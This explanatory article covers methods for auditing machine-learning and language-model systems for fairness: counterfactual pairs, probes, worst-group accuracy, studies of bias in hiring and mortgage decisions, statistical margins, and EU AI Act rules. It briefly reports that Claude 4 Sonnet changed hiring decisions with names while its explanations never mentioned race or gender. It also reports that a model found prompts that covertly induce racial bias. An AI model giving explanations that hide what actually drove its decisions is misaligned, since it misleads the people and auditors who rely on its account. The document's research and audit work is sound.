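Counterfactual pairing stopped the model from using the edited signs of sex, but the model then relied more on hair length, which is correlated with sex. Jung and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant classifier's gap in equalized odds can't exceed a bound set by its sensitivity to such traits. Their method, in the last row, trains a new model to match the average of an ordinary model's representations of the two photographs.

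Jung and colleagues treat hair length as correlated with sex but not caused by it, so a classifier that uses hair length can still be invariant. A tester who counts hairstyle as part of sex would edit hair length too.

A method can also narrow the gap in error rates while only slightly reducing how often the classifier's answer changes within a pair. On the LFW photographs, where the task was to detect smiles, a method aimed at equal error rates reduced the gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but the answer still changed in 16.1% of pairs, compared with 18.1% after ordinary training.

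### Breaking or reversing the correlation

An uncorrelated test set, unlike a random split, has equal numbers of cases in every combination of task label and concept. The tester reports accuracy for the combination where the classifier does worst. The number of cases available in the rarest combination limits how precise this figure can be. With 50 cases per combination and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

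According to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, worst-group accuracy will be high if a model doesn't exploit spurious attributes. This is true only if the task is about equally easy in every group. If one group's photographs are blurrier, an invariant classifier may do badly on them.

The reversed-correlation test goes further. If 90% of the training cases follow the usual pattern, such as female nurses and male surgeons, only 10% of the test cases do. Let a be the accuracy on cases that follow the pattern, b the accuracy on those that break it, and m the share that follow it. The overall accuracy is

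m·a + (1 − m)·b.

Reversing the correlation from 90% to 10% therefore lowers accuracy by 0.8·(a − b). With a = 95% and b = 60%, accuracy falls from 91.5% to 63.5%. If accuracy rises instead, the classifier may have overcorrected and be using the concept in the opposite direction. The reversal adds no information to a report that already gives a and b for the same cases, but it shows how much the difference could matter in use.

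*UNMASK* (2026) uses a less demanding version for text. It takes texts that contain a suspicious cue but do not have the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts that label significantly more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. The two groups of texts may differ in other ways too, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to choose which cues to test with pairs.

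### Retraining the head

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested whether debiasing persists when the model's head is replaced. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies, using either the original training data or one of three debiased versions, then froze the encoder and fitted a new head on the original, biased data.

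The table shows the correlation between a profession's gap in true positive rates and its share of women. A value near zero means the gaps don't follow the stereotype. The last column shows how easily a probe extracts gender, measured by how far it can compress the gender labels.

| Training data | Original head | Retrained head | Gender compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.76 | 0.78 | 4.12 |
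| Gender words deleted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
| Rarer gender repeated in each profession | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.52 |
| Commoner gender cut back in each profession | 0.32 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

Cutting back examples of the more common gender looked by far the most effective, but almost all of the bias returned with the new head. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. In another run, they used the same balanced data to train only a head on an unmodified RoBERTa, and the correlation was just 0.15. Since the encoder had not changed, the improvement came entirely from the head.

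The test predicts what will happen if someone reuses the encoder, but it doesn't show that the original head uses gender. The probe results fit this distinction, since compression explained 5% of the variation in the total gap in true positive rates with the original heads and 45% with the retrained ones.

### Planting a concept

Researchers rarely know which features a real classifier uses, but they can create a case with a known answer by adding an artificial cue to the training data and linking it to the label. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a white square in the corner of an image indicates a car. The model trained with the square was 98.0% accurate on marked test images but 63.0% on clean ones. A model trained without it was 83.5% accurate on marked images and 86.5% on clean ones.

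Jung and colleagues added two cues to small photographs of animals and vehicles. Random noise served as the concept and matched the label 80% of the time. The second cue, a change in contrast, was correlated with the noise. Counterfactual pairing reduced the share of predictions that changed with the noise from 17.9% to 2.1%, but the gap in equalized odds grew from 27.5 to 33.2 points. Because they controlled both cues, they could vary the correlation between them and confirm that a stronger correlation widened the gap. With real faces, they could only infer this from edited hair.

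A planted cue tests a debiasing method or an audit, not the classifier that will be deployed. A method that works on planted white squares may still fail on gender in biographies. Results may not carry over even between established benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared 22 methods on eight benchmarks, most of them with natural correlations. The best method on the bird photographs was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

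Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if ordinary training fails on it. On one benchmark, ImageNetBG, the accuracy of an ordinary model varied between groups by a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on the bird photographs. They also measure how much the correlation adds to the difficulty of the task:

K = log [likelihood of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model / likelihood under an ordinary model].

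K is 1.32 for the birds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the correlation is a major obstacle for the birds but not for NICO++. Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a debiasing method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the intended task.

### Explanation maps

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, asked whether these maps change when debiasing works. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect smiles in CelebA photographs and treated wearing a necktie as the concept. They selected photographs so that the correlation between ties and smiles varied from 0 to 0.8 in the training data and was absent from the test data. They drew a rectangle around the usual position of the tie and used the maps to estimate how much the pixels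 inside it contributed to predictions before and after debiasing.

Adjusting the thresholds left the relevance maps unchanged because it did not change the network. Two adversarial fine-tuning methods reduced the relevance of the tie area, and one of them had the smallest equalized-odds gap. Two methods that remove the concept from the network's internal representations shifted relevance away from the tie most visibly. They also made the error rates more equal, despite having no fairness objective, but lowered accuracy.

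Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and reduced attention to the concept occur together. Their threshold results are an exception, because equalising error rates can leave the model's use of the tie unchanged. Three of their four measures compare the strength of relevance inside the rectangle before and after debiasing. Unless the maps share a common scale, a model whose map is fainter everywhere would also pass these measures. The fourth measure, the share of all relevance that falls inside the rectangle, avoids this problem.

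Maps can miss a shortcut that is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by an added patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A map made with Grad-CAM, a common method, couldn't highlight the missing patch. In the white-square example, however, Grad-CAM's peak fell on the empty corner in 92% of clean images, compared with only 56% for a simpler saliency method. The corner is easy to check only for someone who already knows where the square used to be.

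Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency maps on logical puzzles for which they knew exactly which inputs mattered. Every method missed necessary information in some cases. Even an accurate map doesn't show whether a feature is legitimate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection partly from the left and right markers on X-rays. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung. Only outside knowledge, or images from places where the markers didn't correlate with the infection, could distinguish the legitimate feature from the spurious one.

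### Five constructed classifiers

This invented example shows which tests can separate different kinds of classifier. Each biography contains a job number t, which is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and a gender number g, which is 2 for women and −2 for men. The ordinary test set has the same correlation between job and gender as the training data, and the balanced test set removes it.

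| | t | Ordinary test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Male surgeons | 9 | 450 | 100 |
| Male nurses | −1 | 50 | 100 |
| Female nurses | −9 | 450 | 100 |

The five classifiers work as follows:

- **Invariant:** The representation contains t and g, but the head predicts "surgeon" whenever t is positive.
- **Guarded, with a nonlinear head:** The representation contains p, which is 1 if t is positive and −1 if not, and q, which is 2 or −2 at random for women and 0 for men. The head predicts "surgeon" if p − q²/2 is positive.
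- **Corrected at the threshold:** The representation contains t and g, and the score, t − 2g, favours men. The cut-off is −8 for women and 8 for men, halfway between the scores of surgeons and nurses of each gender.
- **Margin-leaning:** The representation is the single number t + 2g, and the head predicts "surgeon" if it is positive.
- **Damaged:** The representation is p with its sign reversed in a random 30% of biographies from each combination. The head predicts "surgeon" if the result is positive.

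The probe is a logistic regression on the balanced set, and it should score no better than chance. Parity requires the classifier to label equal shares of women and men as surgeons on that set. The classifier must score at least 90% on both accuracy tests. The paired test changes g and everything computed from it, including the choice of cut-off, and none of the classifier's answers should change.

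| Classifier | Probe accuracy | Parity (women, men) | Accuracy, ordinary set | Worst group, balanced set | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 100%, fail | 50%, 50%, pass | 100%, pass | 100%, pass | 0%, pass |
| Guarded, nonlinear head | 50%, pass | 0%, 50%, fail | 95%, pass | 0%, fail | 50%, fail |
| Corrected at the threshold | 100%, fail | 50%, 50%, pass | 100%, pass | 100%, pass | 50%, fail |
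| Margin-leaning | 50%, pass | 50%, 50%, pass | 100%, pass | 100%, pass | 50%, fail |
| Damaged | 50%, pass | 50%, 50%, pass | 70%, fail | 70%, fail | 0%, pass |

The invariant classifier fails only the probe test, because its representation contains a gender number that the head ignores.

The guarded classifier passes the probe test because the group averages match. But its head uses q², which reveals gender, and so it labels every woman a nurse. It therefore violates parity and misclassifies every female surgeon. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set is still 95%, because female surgeons make up only 5% of that set. Switching the gender changes its prediction for every surgeon and for no nurse.

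The threshold-corrected classifier sorts everyone correctly, so it passes the parity and accuracy tests. It fails the probe test because its representation still contains g. Its cut-offs are equivalent to labelling a woman a surgeon if her t is above −4 and a man a surgeon if his t is above 4. A female surgeon with a t of 1 would therefore be labelled a nurse if she were a man, and a male nurse with a t of −1 would be labelled a surgeon if he were a woman.

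The margin-leaning classifier uses the same rule, since t + 2g is positive for women above −4 and men above 4. It passes the parity and accuracy tests and fails the paired test for the same reasons. But its representation is 5 for every surgeon and −5 for every nurse, so no probe can detect gender in it on the balanced set, even with the job label. As in the cases Kumar and colleagues describe, a wide margin favours this rule over the one that uses t alone, because everyone is about 2.2 units from this rule's boundary, while the nearest people are only 1 unit from the other's.

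The damaged classifier makes random errors unrelated to gender, so it passes the probe, parity and paired tests even though it is only 70% accurate in every group.

### The smallest set of tests

An auditor who only wants to identify the invariant classifier needs two of these tests. The paired test rejects the guarded, threshold-corrected and margin-leaning classifiers, and either accuracy test rejects the damaged one. No single test is enough, because each test accepts at least one of the other four classifiers.

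Telling all five apart takes at least three tests, because two pass-or-fail tests have only four possible combinations of results. The paired test has to be one of them, since the invariant and threshold-corrected classifiers get identical results on the other four. The probe has to be another, because the threshold-corrected and margin-leaning classifiers differ only there. With those two tests, the guarded and margin-leaning classifiers still look alike. Worst-group accuracy separates them:

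| Classifier | Paired inputs | Probe | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guarded, nonlinear head | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Corrected at the threshold | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Margin-leaning | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Damaged | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Parity could replace worst-group accuracy here, but it would not show that the damaged classifier is inaccurate. With a nonlinear probe, the guarded classifier would fail the probe test, but all five patterns would still differ from one another. The probe is used only to locate the concept. Requiring classifiers to pass the probe test would reject the invariant classifier.

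The other tests are less informative in this example. Reversing the correlation would lower the guarded classifier's accuracy from 95% to 55% but leave the threshold-corrected and margin-leaning classifiers at 100%. Retraining the invariant classifier's head for the widest margin would turn it into the margin-leaning classifier, but measuring only error rates would not reveal the change.

This reasoning applies to five constructed classifiers with exact results and doesn't prove that three tests are enough for real ones. Suppose 8% of female surgeons' biographies mention a women's college, and a sixth classifier labels those surgeons nurses but otherwise follows t. If the paired test edits only pronouns, none of its answers change. Its worst-group accuracy is 92%, so if its representation also contains g, it gets the same three results as the invariant classifier. A classifier that used gender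 only when t was between −0.5 and 0.5 would also pass, because neither test set contains a biography in that range.

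## What should a fairness audit of a learned system do?

A company that calls its hiring software "debiased" could mean that nobody can work out an applicant's gender from the vectors the software stores, that men and women get interviews at the same rate, or that changing an applicant's gender wouldn't change the decision. An auditor should first find out which of these the company is claiming, because each needs different evidence.

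| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure: nobody can recover the concept from the representation | Attacks by several kinds of probe on new people, with and without the task label | Equal selection rates |
| Equal outcomes: groups have the same selection or error rates | Decisions on a representative sample of real cases, with group labels | A linear probe at chance; unchanged answers in paired inputs |
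| No use: the decision would be the same if only the concept changed | Paired inputs, plus accuracy in the worst group | Equal selection rates; a probe above or at chance |

The claim an audit should test depends on what the system releases. If a hospital shares image vectors with other hospitals, the recipients can train any classifier they like on them, so the hospital has to check whether the vectors reveal the protected attribute. If a recruiter sees only "yes" or "no", the outcomes and the system's use of the attribute matter more. An auditor testing for equal outcomes must also choose whether to compare selection rates or error rates. Calculating error rates requires the correct answer for each person, and employers rarely know how rejected applicants would have performed.

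### What each level of access allows

| Access | Tests it adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Paired inputs; selection and error rates by group | What the representation contains |
| Representations | Probes; a refitted head; edits to the concept inside the model | Whether the debiasing method works in a case with a known answer |
| Permission to retrain | A planted concept; the same method applied to a classifier that never used the concept | Any use of the concept that the test cases don't trigger |

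An auditor can test whether outcomes are equal and whether the system uses the concept by looking only at its outputs. Scores are more informative than yes-or-no answers, because a score can shift without changing the answer. To test whether the system reveals the concept, the auditor needs whatever the recipients will receive, which may be only the score.

### Hiring models in realistic settings

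The result of a fairness audit can depend heavily on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested language models on screening job applicants, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. With simple prompts, four open models had racial gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points in interview rates. When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture, the gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

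Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. An auditor therefore can't predict the result from a simpler prompt, and should test the full prompt that the employer uses.

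For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it treated a military career as a source of transferable skills when the candidate was named Tamika Williams and as a weakness when the candidate was named Todd Baker.

### Instructions compared with editing the model

Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions and also applied their midpoint edit to the four open models. It replaces each vector v with

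v − (v · u − b)u,

where u is the race or gender direction and b is the midpoint between the groups. If women average 3 along the gender direction and men average 1, the edit sets everyone to 2. Every gap fell below 2.5 points, and most fell below 1 point.

The next table shows what else changed. The first results column is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the second is the share of candidates the model would interview in the realistic setting.

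| Model | MMLU, before → after | Interviewed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit probably made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that is unlikely to explain the whole change for this model. Suppose the edit raised every group to the level of the most favoured one, and race and gender affect decisions separately. The average interview rate would then rise by half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, the largest in the study's main results, the rise would be 12 points, but it was 13.5.

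For Mistral, the edit may have closed the gap by lowering the rate for Black candidates to match the rate for White candidates. That 11-point drop would account for 5.5 points of the 6.8-point fall in the average. An audit should therefore report each group's rate before and after debiasing, as well as the gap.

The paired tests support a claim that the edited models make little use of the names and colleges tested, but not a claim of no disclosure, because Karvonen and Marks didn't try to remove every trace of race and gender. Their prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

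Other work supports retesting after an edit like this. *DSO* (2025), which proposes a different way to edit a model's internal activations, found that existing methods only modestly reduced occupation-gender bias in language models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias can worsen others, so the auditor should also test attributes that the developer didn't target.

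Editing requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have, but they can still add an instruction or remove names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested both in Japanese, on 60 résumés that five models scored from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to ignore gender reduced the standardised gap for GPT-4o from 0.38 to 0.29, but the gap for Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.07 to 0.13. Removing the name worked much better, but GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42% of the cases, which an audit would miss if it left out refusals.

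### One model, several decisions

A model can favour different groups in different decisions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment. The models did all of this twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

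Every model estimated a higher average salary for men in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The job lists for men included only slightly more management jobs than those for women. The assessments used more words for warmth and fewer for agency when describing women, largely because the women's résumés did too. Most recent audits of interview decisions have found gaps in favour of women, so an employer that uses a model both to choose interviewees and to set pay needs to audit both decisions.

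The salary gap also had two sources: the job descriptions and the explicit markers of gender. The men's résumés used phrases like "technical lead" where the women's used "people manager". On 300 résumés with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when they were given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they were given the role of an expert. Where Keita and colleagues could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who edits only names and pronouns would miss the rest.

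### From scores to places

An auditor should report both the percentage-point gap and the ratio between groups' selection rates, because a stricter cut-off can shrink the gap while making the relative difference larger. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution in two groups of equal size, and the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the cut-off selects half of all applicants, 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the lower-scoring group get through, so the lower-scoring group is 15% less likely to be selected. If it selects about 5%, the rates are 6.1% and 4.0%. The gap has shrunk from 8 percentage points to about 2, but the lower-scoring group is now 34% less likely to be selected.

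*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found a similar problem in 18 models that evaluated anonymised résumés with subtle social and cultural cues. When the models scored candidates and the top scorers were shortlisted, some models had small gaps between groups but were still far from the ideal result, probably because small shifts in scores decided who made the list. Asking the models for reasons tended to increase bias, but the effect varied between models and wasn't statistically significant.

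The link between scores and outcomes is even less direct when a system matches many applicants to many places, because raising one applicant's score can displace another, who then displaces a third. In *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, Singh and Prasad (2026) tested an eraser similar to LEACE in such systems. They proved a limit on how much the edit can reduce the quality of the matches when all applicants rank the places in the same order and all places rank the applicants in the same order.

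Their test before deployment has three possible results: pass, reject, or out of scope, meaning the system is too far from this condition. A simple factorization model stayed close enough in 90% to 100% of cases, while two common neural designs never did. A pass therefore doesn't carry over to a system with a different encoder.

### Equal decisions with race still inside

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, argue that testing outputs isn't enough. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White people. The approval rates were 27.1% and 27.3%. The decision differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 favouring the Black-associated name.

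These results support the claim of equal outcomes, but they don't establish strict invariance, because changing the name changed the decision in 1.5% of pairs. Swapping two names associated with the same race might have changed the decision just as often, so an auditor should run that comparison too.

Inside the model, the average difference between the two sets of applications grew through most of the layers. The researchers added this difference to the model's middle layers as it processed 32 approved applications with White-associated names. Adding it at 40 times its natural size turned almost every approval into a denial. Edits in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the applications with Black-associated names were instead more sensitive to these edits.

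This shows that the model contains a racial signal that could change its decisions if amplified, but not that the model uses race in ordinary decisions, where the signal is 40 times smaller. The experiments on prompts are more relevant to an audit. A second language model found instructions that lowered approval rates for Black-associated names without openly asking for racial bias. An output audit therefore covers only the prompts the auditor tried. If users can write their own, the auditor needs to test a range of them.

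### How many people an audit needs

If an auditor measures an accuracy of p on n people, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side. These are the margins at 80% accuracy:

| People in each group | Margin for one group | Margin for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

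With 50 people in each group, an auditor can't reliably distinguish 80% accuracy from 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 75%, the auditor needs about 1,100 people in each group.

Groups also get much smaller when the auditor divides them by task label. If 10% of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority and 20% of those are qualified, the group's true positive rate is based on only 20 people. If that rate is 80%, its 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points in either direction.

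Small groups also make the worst-group score look too low. With 28 professions and two genders, there are 56 groups. If a classifier is 80% accurate in every group and the auditor tests 50 people in each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 67% by chance. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy.

Paired inputs need fewer cases than separate samples because both versions have the same qualifications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White-associated name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black-associated name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. With two separate samples of 24,024 people each, the margin would be 0.9 points if the model selected about half of them.

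A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. The auditor should set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With 1,000 people in each group and a measured gap of 1 point, the interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5 points. The system would pass with a limit of 5 points but not with a limit of 3.

### When nobody recorded the concept

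Many companies don't know their applicants' race or gender, so an auditor may have to infer it from names, addresses or writing style. Random errors in such a proxy make gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the proxy misclassifies 10% of each, the measured gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true one, so a gap of 20 points looks like 16.

Errors in inferred group labels can make selection rates look unequal when they are equal, if those errors are related to the system's decisions. Suppose a classifier selects 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. A proxy that infers gender from writing style labels ten of the selected women as men and everyone else correctly. The measured rates are then 40 out of 90 for women (44%) and 60 out of 110 for men (55%). To check for this, the auditor needs true group labels for at least a sample of both selected and rejected people.

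Some erasers can work without concept labels. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used people's descriptions of themselves instead. Their classifier predicts whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, is helpful. Their method, H-SAL, works as follows:

1. It encodes each question and answer as a vector x, and the writer's profile text as a vector h.
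2. It calculates the average of xhᵀ, a matrix that records how each feature of x varies with each feature of h.
3. It finds the k directions in x that vary most strongly with the profiles, and deletes them.

In many settings, this reduced gaps between groups as much as erasing the attribute with explicit labels, and sometimes more. But it could also lower accuracy. Profiles include degrees and jobs as well as personal background, and expertise may be part of what makes an answer helpful.

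The method works only if the profile reflects the concept in the same directions as the answer does. Shao and colleagues derive a bound for this. If the answers and profiles have a correlation of r along their most strongly related direction, the profiles and the concept have a correlation of s, and both correlations involve the same direction in the profiles, then the correlation between the answers and the concept is at least

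rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

If r and s are both 0.9, the bound is 0.62. If both are 0.7, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. A profile that is only moderately related to gender may still help in practice, but the developer has to test whether it does.

That test needs the missing labels. Shao and colleagues inferred gender by matching users' display names to records of baby names in England and Wales, so their gender results also depend on a proxy. Paired inputs avoid this problem because the auditor creates the names and knows which group each one is meant to signal, but paired inputs can't show whether real applicants get equal outcomes.

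### Who should choose the attacker

Once the developer has finalized the eraser, someone else should design the probe that tests it. A developer who chooses the only probe may choose one that the eraser was designed to defeat, such as a linear probe after LEACE. Even if the probe is stronger, the developer may have adjusted the eraser until that probe failed.

The audit should give its attacker any information a real attacker could obtain. He and colleagues describe a hospital that receives image vectors from several sites. Without access to the eraser, the hospital can look up which of its own patients had a chest tube, train a classifier on their vectors, and apply it to vectors from the other sites' patients. If the vectors come with diagnoses, the hospital can use those too, so the audit should measure leakage conditional on diagnosis.

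The auditor should try several kinds of classifier, choose the best on validation data and report its result on new people. Choosing on the final test data would make leakage look worse than it is. Because an average can hide one label for which the attack succeeds, He and colleagues also recommend reporting each task label separately. Even a thorough attack gives only a lower limit on leakage, so the report should state which classifiers the auditor tried and how many labelled examples each was trained on.

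### When to audit again

Changing the model can reverse the direction of the bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-associated names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-associated names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. An employer that switches models therefore can't rely on an audit of the previous one.

A model's bias can also change when it is given new job advertisements. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that advertisements with assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates. Wording that emphasised community partly reversed this. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of candidates who weren't White.

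Which tests the auditor has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New population or new kinds of input | All of them |
| New head, same encoder and edit | Paired inputs, selection rates and error rates |
| New task, same encoder and edit | The same tests, plus conditional leakage for the new task label |
| New encoder or new edit | All of them |

If the head changes, the earlier probe results still hold for the same population, but bias may return, as it did when Orgad and colleagues refitted the head.

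### What the law requires and allows

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The term "bias audit" can refer to tests of different claims. Comparing selection rates tests whether outcomes are equal, but showing that a tool doesn't use race or gender also requires a test such as paired applications. This distinction may soon matter in court, because in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

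The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July 2026 postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The amendments also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias, and those rules already apply.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sensitive data includes racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. It doesn't include gender or age, so these special conditions don't apply to them, although ordinary data protection law still does.

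The amendments also extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that harmful bias can arise in these cases too, for example in tools that assess applications for public permits. Article 4a states that the permission does not oblige these groups to test.

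The article covers bias that may harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. This fits claims about equal outcomes and use of the concept better than claims about disclosure. The article doesn't specify a measure or a maximum gap.

Three of its six conditions directly affect how an auditor can work:

- **Other data must be inadequate.** Synthetic or anonymised data must be unable to do the job. Paired applications with invented names may be enough to test for use of race, but measuring outcomes for real applicants usually requires their actual group labels.
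- **Other parties may not access the sensitive data.** This makes it harder to bring in an outside attacker. One possible solution is for the auditor to write the tests and the developer to run them without sharing the data.
- **The data must be deleted once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.** A later audit may therefore need new labels, so the developer should plan how to collect them before deleting the old ones.

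The other conditions require technical limits on reuse, strict control of access, and a written record of why the processing was necessary.
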